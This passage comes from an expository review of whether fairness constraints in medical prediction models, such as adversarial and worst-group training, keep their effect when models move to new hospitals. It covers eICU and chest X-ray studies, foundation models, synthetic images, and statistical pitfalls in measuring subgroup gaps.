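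The researchers also removed the features that differed most between the countries. These were temperature, which staff in Vietnam measured under the arm with non-digital thermometers, and respiratory rate, which busy staff there may not always have counted carefully. Removing temperature raised the AUROC in Vietnam to 0.768 and barely changed it overall. Removing respiratory rate, the most useful feature, narrowed the spread of false positive rates to 0.196 but lowered the AUROC both in Vietnam and overall. Singh and colleagues' method of dropping unstable features has the same trade-off whenever an unstable feature is also informative.

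In *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, Lu and Xu (2026) used records of patients with diabetes from 130 American hospitals to predict readmission within 30 days. They trained on one racial group at a time, adding artificial patients to the training data and penalising features that varied between groups, and tested on the other groups. Their method raised AUROC by about two percentage points on average and reduced gaps in equalised odds and demographic parity by more than 25%. But the groups came from the same pool of hospitals, so the results don't show how well the method would work at a new hospital.

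### Worst-group training on pooled and separate hospitals

Pfohl and colleagues included the eICU database in their comparison of worst-group methods, described earlier. They split each dataset's patients at random, so the eICU test measures performance across the same pool of hospitals that supplied the training data.

On both intensive care databases, ordinary training did best overall and in every group examined, including the worst-off. For predicting death at Stanford, the researchers also trained many models and kept the one with the highest AUROC in its worst group. This raised the overall AUROC by about 0.007, from 0.827, but did not improve the worst group's AUROC, and it increased the overall calibration error. The comparison may have slightly disadvantaged worst-group training, because the researchers reused the network size and learning rate that had suited ordinary training.

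Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested models at new hospitals in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They took 30,680 patients from the eICU database and predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They trained on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast, and tested on 10,827 patients from 52 hospitals in the South. Their worst-group training used the regions as groups.

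Ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, and worst-region training reached 0.856. Six other methods, all designed to find patterns that hold in every region, scored between 0.866 and 0.876. The ordinary model lost nothing by being trained elsewhere, since a model trained only on southern patients reached 0.852. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that models lost almost no AUROC when they moved between American regions. Putting more weight on consistency between regions lowered performance in the South. On this evidence, a developer who adds such protection when there is no real shift between regions can expect to lose a little accuracy.

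Zhang and colleagues made the test harder by creating shortcuts in the data. In one experiment, they gave the model an extra feature that copied the outcome, with errors. The copy was wrong for 0% to 20% of patients in the training regions but for 90% of patients in the South. In milder versions, it was wrong more often in the training regions, which made it less useful for prediction there. In another experiment, they removed patients until men died far more often than women in all three training regions (60% to 80% against 5% to 15%) but less often in the South (10% against 50%). The table gives the AUROC in the South.

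| Shortcut | Ordinary training | Worst-region training | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.876 |
| Copy of outcome, wrong for 0% to 20% in training | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.400 |
| Copy of outcome, wrong for 20% to 40% in training | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.726 |
| Copy of outcome, wrong for 40% to 60% in training | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Sex, not given to the model | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.782 |
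| Sex, given to the model | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.657 |

Worst-region training never made a clear difference. With the strongest shortcut, every method did worse than random guessing, although a model that ignored the planted feature would have had an AUROC of about 0.87. How the researchers chose between trained models mattered much more. They first compared performance on held-out patients from the training regions. When they instead used 1,846 patients from hospitals with no recorded region, in whom the planted feature was uninformative, the AUROC of ordinary training rose from 0.305 to 0.678. A small sample from a hospital unlike the training ones may therefore help more than a special training method.

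The sex experiment also measured fairness. In the South, the ordinary model's sensitivity was 25 percentage points higher for men than for women when the model did not receive the patient's sex, and 53 points higher when it did. Worst-region training gave almost identical gaps of 25 and 54 points. Some of the other methods had smaller gaps, but they generally had a lower AUROC.

One reason is that men were more likely than women to die in all three training regions. A model that relied on sex did well in each of them, including the worst, so nothing in training discouraged that reliance. The same would happen if a group's recorded outcomes were misleading in the same way at every hospital in a developer's data. The experiment is also a limited test of fairness constraints, because the groups were regions and no method tried to equalise anything between men and women.

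Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained only on the test region's own patients beat the transferable methods in almost all cases. That model also relied on local shortcuts, but they worked in that region. A hospital with enough patients may therefore do better with its own model than with an imported one designed to be robust.

### Borrowing patients from other hospitals

Pfohl and colleagues suggested that collecting more data from the affected groups could help where changes in training did not. A single hospital often can't do that, but it may be able to use records from other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with 12 hospitals from the eICU database. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for White, Black and other patients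 at the first hospital. That hospital always supplied at least half of the training data, so the study tested the effect of adding outside data to a hospital's own, not how a model performs at a new hospital.

The effect varied by hospital and by group. At one hospital, adding patients from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for the "Other" group in nearly every comparison. That group made up 5% of the hospital's patients, or about 20 in a test set of 400, so some of the variation must be noise. Adding patients from the same hospital usually helped, but adding another hospital's patients often helped more.

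The researchers then looked for a rule that would tell a hospital whose data to borrow. They tried three plausible ones:

- choose the source with the highest proportion of patients from the group;
- choose the source with the most patients from the group;
- choose the source whose patients in that group most resemble the hospital's own.

None of them reliably predicted an improvement in the group's accuracy. A source can have many Black patients whose illnesses or outcomes differ from those of Black patients at the hospital that needs the data.

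A fourth measure, which Tan and colleagues call mean discrepancy, did track accuracy. It is the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. If a model predicting death flags 20% of a group and 12% die, the discrepancy is eight percentage points. Sources that reduced the discrepancy tended to improve accuracy.

The relationship is partly arithmetic. The discrepancy is the difference between the numbers of false alarms and missed cases, divided by the size of the group, and the error rate is their sum divided by the same size. The error rate therefore can't be smaller than the discrepancy. The rule also requires outcomes from the hospital's own patients, so a hospital that hasn't recorded any yet can't use it.

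The researchers also recalibrated the models with isotonic regression, using 200 patients held back from the training mixture. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, middle and worst source for each group.

| Group | Source | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Best | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Black | Median | +0.6 | +1.5 |
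| Black | Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | Best | +6.1 | +8.7 |
| Other | Median | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | Best | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| White | Median | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| White | Worst | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing a good source and recalibrating generally works best and also improves the worst cases. Their figures support this for White patients. For Black patients, however, recalibration worsened both the best and worst results, and for the "Other" group it increased a loss of 3.4 points to 13. A likely reason is that a single correction for all patients mostly fits the largest group, and a sample of 200 patients includes few from the others.

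The best-source figures are also optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to identify the best source. The median is a better guide to what a hospital would get without a reliable rule for choosing a source. Without recalibration, the median improvement was about one percentage point in every group, smaller than the reported standard error or close to it.

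## Experiments with medical images from several hospitals

The NHS experiments followed a handful of networks to three new trusts. Medical images allow much larger tests, because several hospitals have published collections of chest X-rays labelled with the patients' age and sex. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 neural networks on X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and tested them on five collections from other sources. (Their team, based mainly at MIT, is not the one that ran the NHS experiments.)

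### Six training methods and six collections

Each network estimated the probability of one of four labels. The table shows the percentage of X-rays with each label in each collection. The SIIM collection has labels only for collapsed lungs.

| Collection | Place | X-rays | No finding | Fluid around the lungs | Collapsed lung | Enlarged heart | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (home) | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
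| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0 | 38.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 16.0 |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4 | – | 0.9 |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 22.6 |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 22.6 | 5.1 |

The researchers found statistically significant differences in both images and disease rates between Boston and the other sites, so this is a test under compound shift. They grouped patients in four ways: by age, by sex, by race, and by sex and race together. For each label and grouping they compared six training methods:

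- ordinary training, with no constraint;
- resampling;
- GroupDRO, the worst-group method;
- DANN, which connects an adversary to the network's internal representation;
- CDANN, which uses the same kind of adversary but takes the patient's diagnosis into account;
- weight averaging, a general method for making networks more robust, which ignores groups.

They ran each method with 12 randomly chosen sets of settings and three random starts, which gives 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 networks. The preprint, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, has the same main counts, correlations and p-values. Its methods section lists 15 sets of settings, but that would make 4,320 networks, so 12 is probably right.

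The researchers measured fairness by comparing two groups at a time, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over, on the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. This is the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "no finding", which is the share of ill patients whom the network classifies as healthy.

### Fairer in Boston, at a cost in calibration

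Ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points on new patients from Boston, with the largest between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the false negative rates of the oldest and youngest patients differed by 20 points. GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap with a similar AUROC, and the same pattern held for other labels and groupings and for a collection of eye images. In a collection of skin images, the gaps were already under two points, so there was little to correct.

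The researchers also froze each network and trained a simple regression model to predict the patient's group from the network's internal representation. Networks whose representations allowed more accurate predictions had larger fairness gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples they highlight. This is consistent with networks using group membership as a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that they do, since a network can encode a patient's age without using it to make the diagnosis.

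For "no finding", the fairer networks, which had smaller gaps in error rates between groups, had larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. This is expected from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem wherever disease rates differ between groups. The fairer networks also had lower average precision and F1 scores, two measures that depend on how many of the flagged patients have the condition.

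### Accuracy carried over more reliably than fairness

A network's AUROC in Boston correlated strongly with its AUROC elsewhere for all 16 combinations of label and grouping. The correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was at least 0.5 in eight combinations, positive but weaker in three, and negative in five.

The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was as high as 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, so the networks that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs in White men and Black women, the correlation was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest to these two groups in Boston tended to be less fair to them at Stanford, the only outside collection that records race.

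These correlations measure whether the networks keep the same fairness ranking at another hospital, not how large the gaps become. If every network has a small gap in Boston, the differences between them are mostly noise, and the correlation will be weak even if the gaps stay small. A weak or negative correlation therefore doesn't show that the constraints did harm, but it does show that a developer can't assume the fairest network in Boston will also be the fairest elsewhere.

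The test may also have been easier than real use. The researchers set the cut-offs separately for each dataset to maximise the F1 score. If they also did this for the outside collections, they adapted the cut-offs to the new patients, which a hospital can't do until it has recorded outcomes. In the NHS experiments, an unadjusted cut-off gave very different false positive rates at different trusts.

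### Choosing a network without data from the new hospital

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with only Boston data should choose a network. They discarded any network whose AUROC in Boston was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary network. From the rest, they selected one by each of eight rules, such as the smallest fairness gap in Boston or the least information about the patient's group. They then compared each chosen network with an "oracle", the network that turned out to be fairest in an outside collection. They judged each rule by how much its network's fairness gap in that collection exceeded the oracle's, averaged over 42 settings.

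Choosing the network that revealed the least about the patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. A second comparison used the network from each training method that was fairest in Boston. Of these, DANN's had the smallest average excess gap outside Boston.

The sizes of these advantages appear only in a chart. The published text instead gives p-values, such as 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ordinary training, which suggest overwhelming evidence. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, an MIT news article, Trafton describes adversarially trained networks as "slightly" fairer on new patients than those trained with worst-group methods.

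These p-values can't come from comparing the 42 settings. The researchers used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two lists of numbers by their ranks. With 42 numbers in each list, the p-value can't be below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if every number in one list is below every number in the other. The lists must have been much longer. They probably contained the 1,000 averages that the researchers calculated for each method by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a result on random resamples of the data.

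If so, one can use each p-value to calculate the share of pairs of resamples in which the better method had the smaller excess gap.

| Comparison | Reported p-value | Share of pairs that favour the better method |
|---|---|---|
| Least group information (by accuracy) against smallest gap in Boston | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 76% |
| Least group information (by AUROC) against smallest gap in Boston | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 59% |
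| DANN against ordinary training | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 80% |

A share of 50% would mean no difference. Shares of 76% and 80% correspond to one-sided p-values of roughly 0.2 for a difference between the averages, which is weak evidence. With 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000, the reported p-values would have been far smaller still, even with no hospitals added. Comparing the methods setting by setting might be more convincing, because some settings are probably difficult for every network.

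The 42 settings also come from only five sources: 16 from Stanford, eight each from the NIH collection, Alicante and Hanoi, and two from SIIM. All eight settings that involve race come from Stanford, so the study tests racial fairness with data from only one outside source.

Some settings contain very few patients. The Hanoi collection has about 44 X-rays with a collapsed lung. If the condition is equally common at all ages, only about two of them come from patients aged 80 or over, so one missed case changes that group's false negative rate by 50 points. This noise improves the oracle's results, because the oracle picks whichever network happened to do best on those few X-rays.

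The evidence that less group information leads to fairer results at new hospitals is therefore suggestive at best. In Trafton's article, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, more cautiously advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model on their own patients, and to train their own model when they have enough data.

### When removing group information can help

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) asked whether removing group information from a network can ever improve its diagnoses. They divide the features of an image into those caused by the disease and those caused by the patient's group. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, the lesion is a disease feature and the surrounding skin colour is a group feature. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add no information about the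 diagnosis once the disease features are known.

They then define two things that a method for removing group information should achieve. It should be effective, meaning that it removes group information that an ordinary network would have encoded. It should also be harmless, meaning that it keeps everything in the image that helps with the diagnosis in the test data. They prove that no method can achieve both if the training and test patients come from the same distribution:

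1. A well-trained ordinary network encodes group information only if this helps it to predict the diagnosis in the training data. An effective method therefore needs biased training data.
2. If group information also helps in the test data, removing it loses something useful. A harmless method therefore needs unbiased test data.
3. The same distribution can't be both biased and unbiased.

The earlier scan example fits this logic, since ignoring the patient's group improved accuracy only where the link between group and disease had reversed. The proof assumes that the ordinary network has learned to ignore irrelevant information. A network trained on too little data may not have learned this, and removing group information could then help even without a shift.

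The proof is about diagnostic information, not fairness gaps, so it doesn't contradict the Boston results, in which adversarial training narrowed gaps without improving overall performance.

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of a shift between training and test data, using five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They studied 11 combinations of dataset and patient grouping. In each, they altered the training data for half of the patients with the disease in one group, such as women, non-White patients or people over 60. They trained 660 ordinary and adversarial networks in total and tested them on patients from the same collection whose data were unaltered.

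| Bias added to the training data | What the researchers did | Effect of adversarial training on unaltered patients |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Blurred the images | More accurate for the affected group, if the images strongly reveal the group |
| Prevalence | Removed the patients | Little benefit |
| Labelling | Recorded the patients as healthy | Little benefit |

When the researchers added no bias, adversarial training left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in all 11 combinations, as the proof predicts. Under all three kinds of bias, the results also depended on how easily a network could identify the group from the image. Where this was hard, adversarial training made diagnoses much less accurate for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that the group and disease features are more entangled in those images, so removing one damages the other. An adversary that also took the diagnosis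 into account, like the one in CDANN, produced the same pattern.

The weak result for prevalence bias is surprising, because Makar and D'Amour found that an equalised odds penalty helped when the link between sex and pneumonia changed. One possible reason is that the bias was weaker. Removing half of one group's cases would cut a disease rate of 30% to about 18%, a far smaller difference between the groups than in Makar and D'Amour's training data. Using this weaker shortcut would improve an ordinary network's predictions much less in training, so a constraint would have less harm to prevent.

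These tests didn't involve a new hospital either. The unaltered patients were imaged on the same scanners and labelled in the same way as the training patients. The researchers treated the original datasets as unbiased, although they accept that real datasets usually contain some bias.

Neither study found that adversarial training improves diagnosis on patients like those in the training data, and both found that its value for other patients varies from one setting to another. Neural networks can very easily identify age, sex and race from chest X-rays. Jones and colleagues found adversarial training most useful under this condition, so DANN's small advantage outside Boston fits their results.

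The studies by Yang and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues differ mainly in what they measure and recommend. Yang and colleagues compare the gaps between groups, which can shrink because the better-served group does worse. Jones and colleagues would detect this because they compare each group's accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the network that reveals least about the patient's group, while Jones and colleagues argue that a developer first needs to know what kind of bias the training data contain.

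### Two ways to remove group information

The goal of DANN is for the network's internal representation to have the same distribution in every group, while CDANN's goal requires this only among patients with the same diagnosis. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that fully achieving the first goal implies demographic parity and fully achieving the second implies equalised odds.

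Under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their disease rates. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have an enlarged heart, their error rates must total at least 20 percentage points, however clear the X-rays are.

Parikh and colleagues tested both goals on five non-clinical datasets with a method that enforces them more strictly than an adversary does. The table shows the results for Adult, an American dataset for predicting income. The calibration gap is the difference between groups in how far the average prediction lies from the observed rate.

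| Training | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Same representation in every group | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Same representation among people with the same outcome | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Making the representation identical in every group made the error rates less equal than ordinary training did. Matching it only among people with the same outcome largely equalised the error rates but worsened calibration. On a dataset about crime in American communities, however, this second method widened the equalised odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28. Parikh and colleagues report that experiments on two diagnoses from the Stanford X-rays also support their argument. None of these tests involved moving a model to a new site.

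This makes the results from Boston harder to explain. Yang and colleagues measured gaps in error rates, and disease rates differed between most of the groups in their data. In theory, CDANN should have suited that measure better than DANN, but DANN did best on average outside Boston.

Parikh and colleagues suggest a general explanation for the gains reported in earlier studies. Most of the popular methods fail to remove group information, which separate classifiers trained afterwards can still detect, and the gains probably depend on this failure. An adversary that only partly succeeds may reduce a network's reliance on the group without forcing the groups' scores to match. If that happened in Boston, strengthening the adversary could make the network less fair. A simpler explanation is that DANN may have little advantage, since the evidence for one is weak.

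### Foundation models

Many newer imaging tools start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge number of images. Developers usually freeze this network and train only a small final component for each diagnosis. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined the fairness of these tools, but mostly on data from the hospitals where the tools were developed.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a fairness constraint. The researchers used a mathematical transformation to delete any information about sex, race or age that a linear model could use from three frozen foundation models. On Stanford X-rays, this narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often ill patients were classified as healthy. The researchers calculated the transformation from all the patients, including those in the test,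 and present it as an experiment, not a method for clinical use.

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found no such link between group information and fairness. The researchers built diagnostic tools from different layers of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model, and tested them on the Boston collection. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 compared with about 0.95 for the late layers. But the tools built on early layers had some of the largest differences in performance between groups.

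This conflicts with the strong correlations that Yang and colleagues found on the same collection, but the two studies compared groups differently. Gupta and colleagues compared AUROC after resampling the test patients so that groups had equal disease rates, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a cut-off. A tool can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more cases in one of them. Even so, a developer who chose a foundation model's layers by how little they reveal about race could end up with a less fair tool.

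Training on balanced data doesn't reliably improve fairness either. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), researchers retrained several foundation models on a balanced set of chest X-rays. One model, GLoRIA, became fairer across age and sex, but the others became less fair.

Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, collected ten sets of mammograms from different countries, including one of their own from Lebanon. They trained a small classifier on features from MammoCLIP, a foundation model for mammograms, to distinguish healthy, benign and malignant cases. Its average F1 score fell from 0.73 on the dataset that supplied its training data to 0.32 on the others. Some of the fall is due to the datasets having very different mixes of diagnoses.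 The Lebanese set, for example, had 1,993 benign scans and two malignant ones.

Pooling the training data raised the F1 score to 0.65. The researchers then tried GroupDRO and adversarial training, treating each dataset as a group, in place of patient groups. For diagnosis, both scored lower than plain pooling, at 0.57 and 0.54. For classifying breast density, GroupDRO raised the score from 0.59 to 0.66 and cut its variation between datasets from 0.17 to 0.08. Every dataset in these comparisons had supplied training images, so the results show how to serve known sites more evenly, as do the NHS experiments that treated the hospital as the protected group.

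*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports results at a second site, but for conventional networks. The researchers replaced the final layer of a chest X-ray network with XGBoost and retrained only that part. Combining this with active learning, in which the developer selects the most informative cases for further training, reduced bias across sex, age and race the most, on both the original data and a shifted dataset. They used the Stanford and Boston collections and found the method at least competitive with adversarial training and reweighting.

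### Synthetic images instead of a constraint

Developers can also try to fill gaps in the training data with synthetic images. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. They used these models to generate images for particular diagnoses and, in some experiments, for particular patient groups or hospitals. They then trained a diagnostic network on the synthetic images, usually mixed with real ones.

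They tested the approach on three kinds of images. All the changes in the table are relative to a network trained without synthetic images, so a 5% rise would take an AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84.

| Task | Images used to train the generator | Result at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in microscope slides | Three training hospitals | Accuracy 48.5% higher than with no image alterations, and 3.2% higher than with simple colour changes |
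| Five findings on chest X-rays | Stanford only | AUROC 5.2% higher, and its gap between men and women 44.6% smaller |
| High-risk skin conditions, with few training images from one sex | United States, plus unlabelled images from the test sites | Sensitivity 63.5% higher, and its gap between the sexes about 7.5 times smaller |

The chest X-ray test is the most relevant to a new hospital, because the researchers used no images from the NIH collection until the final test. Accuracy and fairness both improved there, which few of the constraints in this field have achieved. But the generator received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex, so the synthetic images weren't designed to balance men and women. The network did best when it trained on synthetic images alone. The gap between men and women may therefore have narrowed because the network generalises better for everyone.

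The gap between the sexes is also measured in AUROC, so their error rates could still differ at the hospital's chosen cut-off. The NIH collection doesn't record race, so the researchers could measure the racial gap only at Stanford, where it fell by 31.7%.

In the skin experiment, the researchers did ask for equal numbers of images from each sex. They had limited the training data to at most 100 real images from the under-represented sex, which was more common among the Australian test patients. This setup favours any method that helps the smaller group. They had also trained the generator on unlabelled Australian images, so that site was not entirely new, but this advantage is realistic because a hospital can often supply unlabelled images long before it has confirmed diagnoses.

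The researchers didn't compare synthetic images with adversarial training or any other parity constraint. The closest comparison was with oversampling the smaller group's real images in the skin experiment, which improved performance and narrowed the gap slightly. Synthetic images did much better at the Australian site.

Ktena and colleagues also had dermatologists assess the synthetic skin images, and the dermatologists judged about half of them good enough for a diagnosis. Their first-choice diagnosis matched the intended condition for 56% of the synthetic images, and in a separate comparison dermatologists reached 54% on real ones. The researchers warn that a generator can reproduce the biases in its training data or produce wrong images for rare combinations of group and disease. Developers most need extra images for these combinations, but also have the fewest real ones to check them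 against.

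## How to measure the effect, and why published results disagree

Published effects of fairness constraints on performance at new hospitals range from clear gains to clear losses. Some of this variation is real, because new hospitals differ from the original ones in different ways. Much of the rest comes from how researchers design their comparisons, how few patients some groups contain, and which results researchers report.

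### Four results, not two

Measuring what happens to a constraint's effect when a model moves takes four results: the constrained and unconstrained models, each at the home hospital and at the new one. The effect at one hospital is the constrained result minus the unconstrained result. The change in that effect is a difference of differences:

(constrained − unconstrained, new hospital) − (constrained − unconstrained, home hospital).

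Here is an invented example.

| | Home hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity gap, unconstrained model | 8 points | 10 points |
| Sensitivity gap, constrained model | 1 point | 6 points |
| Effect of the constraint on the gap | −7 points | −4 points |
| AUROC, unconstrained model | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, constrained model | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Effect of the constraint on AUROC | −0.02 | +0.01 |

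The difference of differences for the gap is −4 − (−7) = +3, so the constraint narrows the gap by four points at the new hospital instead of seven. For AUROC, it is 0.01 − (−0.02) = +0.03.

A hospital choosing between the two models needs only the right-hand column, where the constrained model is better on both measures. The difference of differences matters more to a developer, who wants to know how well home results predict results elsewhere, but it can mislead on its own. If the constraint lowered AUROC by 0.05 at home and by 0.02 at the new hospital, the difference would again be +0.03, even though the constrained model would be worse in both places.

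Most designs leave out at least one of the four results. The table uses the invented example to show what a reader might wrongly conclude from each incomplete design.

| Results reported | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| Both models, home hospital only | The constraint will narrow the gap by seven points elsewhere too |
| Constrained model only, both hospitals | The constraint failed, because the gap grew from one point to six |
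| Unconstrained model only, both hospitals | A constraint would have kept the gap small |
| Both models, new hospital only | The constraint kept its full effect in the move |

The Israeli study of imported risk scores compared models with and without a fairness constraint, but only within one insurer's population. The study of skin photographs from Colombia tested only an unconstrained model. The NHS adversarial study reported results for both models at both the original and the new hospital. Adversarial training narrowed the spread of sensitivity by 0.017 at Oxford and 0.001 at Portsmouth, a difference in differences of 0.016.

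The two models must also be identical apart from the constraint. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* did not test the same neural network without the adversary, so the researchers couldn't separate the adversary's effect from that of a more complex model. They recommend adding this comparison in future work.

### Where a gap at the new hospital comes from

Let L₁ and L₂ be a model's error rates in two groups. The gap at the new hospital is then

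L₁(new) − L₂(new) = [L₁(home) − L₂(home)] + [change in L₁ − change in L₂],

where each change is the rate at the new hospital minus the rate at home. The gap is therefore the home gap plus the unequal effect of the shift on the two groups.

Yang and colleagues used this decomposition in their chest X-ray study. They trained an unconstrained network at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding, then tested it in Boston. At Stanford, its false positive rates (ill patients classified as healthy) differed by only 0.1 percentage points between men and women. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, and the gap was 3.2 points. (They give the Stanford gap as −0.1, but the figures add up only if women had the higher rate there too: 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2.)

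A perfect constraint on the Stanford data could have removed only the 0.1 points, unless it also changed how the network responded to patients in Boston. Yang and colleagues found that the unequal effect of the shift was a significant part of the gap in every other setting they examined.

Subtracting the unconstrained model's equation from the constrained model's shows that the difference of differences also equals the amount the shift adds to the constrained model's gap minus the amount it adds to the unconstrained model's gap. If the two amounts are equal, the constraint keeps its full effect.

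A constraint can keep its full effect at a new hospital and still create a gap between groups there. Suppose an unconstrained model's miss rate at its home hospital is six points higher for women than for men, and a constraint removes this gap. At the new hospital, men's cases are harder to detect, which adds six points to men's miss rate under both models. The unconstrained model now has no gap, while the constrained model's miss rate is six points higher for men.

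The constraint moved the gap by six points in the same direction at both hospitals, so the difference of differences is zero. But if the researchers measure only the size of the gap, the constraint narrows it by six points at the original hospital and widens it by six at the new one, a difference of 12 points. The NHS and skin studies used spreads and largest gaps, which don't show which group does worse. Reporting this along with the size of the gap would show whether the constraint stopped working or corrected a problem that the new hospital doesn't have.

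### Chance in small groups

The sensitivity in a group is calculated only from the patients in that group who have the outcome. With n such patients and a true sensitivity of s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). If the sensitivity is 85%, the standard error is 8 points with 20 cases and 2.5 points with 200. A model that detects 17 of 20 cases could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from 64% to 95%.

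Chance alone produces gaps in measured sensitivity between groups. If a model is equally sensitive in a group with 200 cases and one with 20, the measured sensitivities will still differ by almost seven percentage points on average. The largest gap between any two groups tends to grow as more groups are compared. With five groups of 20 cases each and no true differences, it will average about 19 points.

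When a group is small, the measured gap in performance, whether large or small, is weak evidence of whether a model is fair. To have a four in five chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities of 85% and 80%, researchers need about 900 patients with the outcome in each group. If 10% of patients have the outcome and the smaller group makes up 5% of all patients, researchers must follow about 180,000 patients.

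*Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection* tested a model for a cancer blood test on newly collected samples, including 68 from African American patients, of whom three (4.4%) had cancer. Before any correction, the AUROC was 0.75 for this group (95% interval 0.27 to 1.00) and 0.85 for the other 296 patients (0.80 to 0.91), 22% of whom had cancer. The first interval is too wide to tell whether the model ranked African American patients less accurately, or whether a correction fixed this. There was more evidence about patients without cancer, 65 of whom were African American. The model gave these 65 significantly lower scores than other patients without cancer.

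Comparing two models on the same patients reduces noise, because only the patients on whom the models disagree affect the measured difference. Suppose a group has 200 cases at the original hospital. The constrained model detects 20 that the other model misses, and misses six that the other detects. Its sensitivity is seven percentage points higher, with a standard error of 2.5. At the new hospital the group has 20 cases, and the constrained model gains two cases and loses one. Its sensitivity is five points higher, with a standard error of 8.6.

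The difference of differences is −2 points, with a 95% interval from about −20 to +16, so the constraint may have kept its whole effect or may be doing harm at the new hospital. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 20 new cases.

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 articles and found that researchers rarely give confidence intervals for fairness measures and mostly do not address sample size.

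### Looking for groups nobody listed

Checking a few listed groups can miss one for which the model is badly calibrated, and checking every combination of traits leaves too few patients in each. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for whether any such group exists. The test doesn't have to identify the group precisely or correct the model, tasks that can take tens or hundreds of thousands of patients.

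To test whether a model underestimates risk in some group by more than a tolerance δ, such as 2.5 percentage points, an auditor with recorded outcomes takes these steps:

1. Split the patients into two parts.
2. On one part, train several models of different kinds to predict by how much the original model underestimates each patient's risk. Call this prediction g.
3. In the other part, rank the patients from the highest g to the lowest.
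4. Go down the ranking, adding up (Y − p − δ) · g, where Y is the outcome (1 or 0) and p is the original model's predicted risk. Record the highest total reached.
5. Repeat this for each model trained in step 2 and keep the highest total of all.
6. Simulate outcomes many times as if every patient's true risk were exactly p + δ, and calculate the highest total each time. If the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, conclude that the model underestimates risk in some group.

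If an underestimated group exists and the models in step 2 can partly identify it, its patients gather near the top of the ranking. As the auditor moves down the ranking, the running total rises through these patients and then falls. The position of the peak roughly indicates the group's size. A more powerful version rotates patients through the two parts so that every patient contributes to both.

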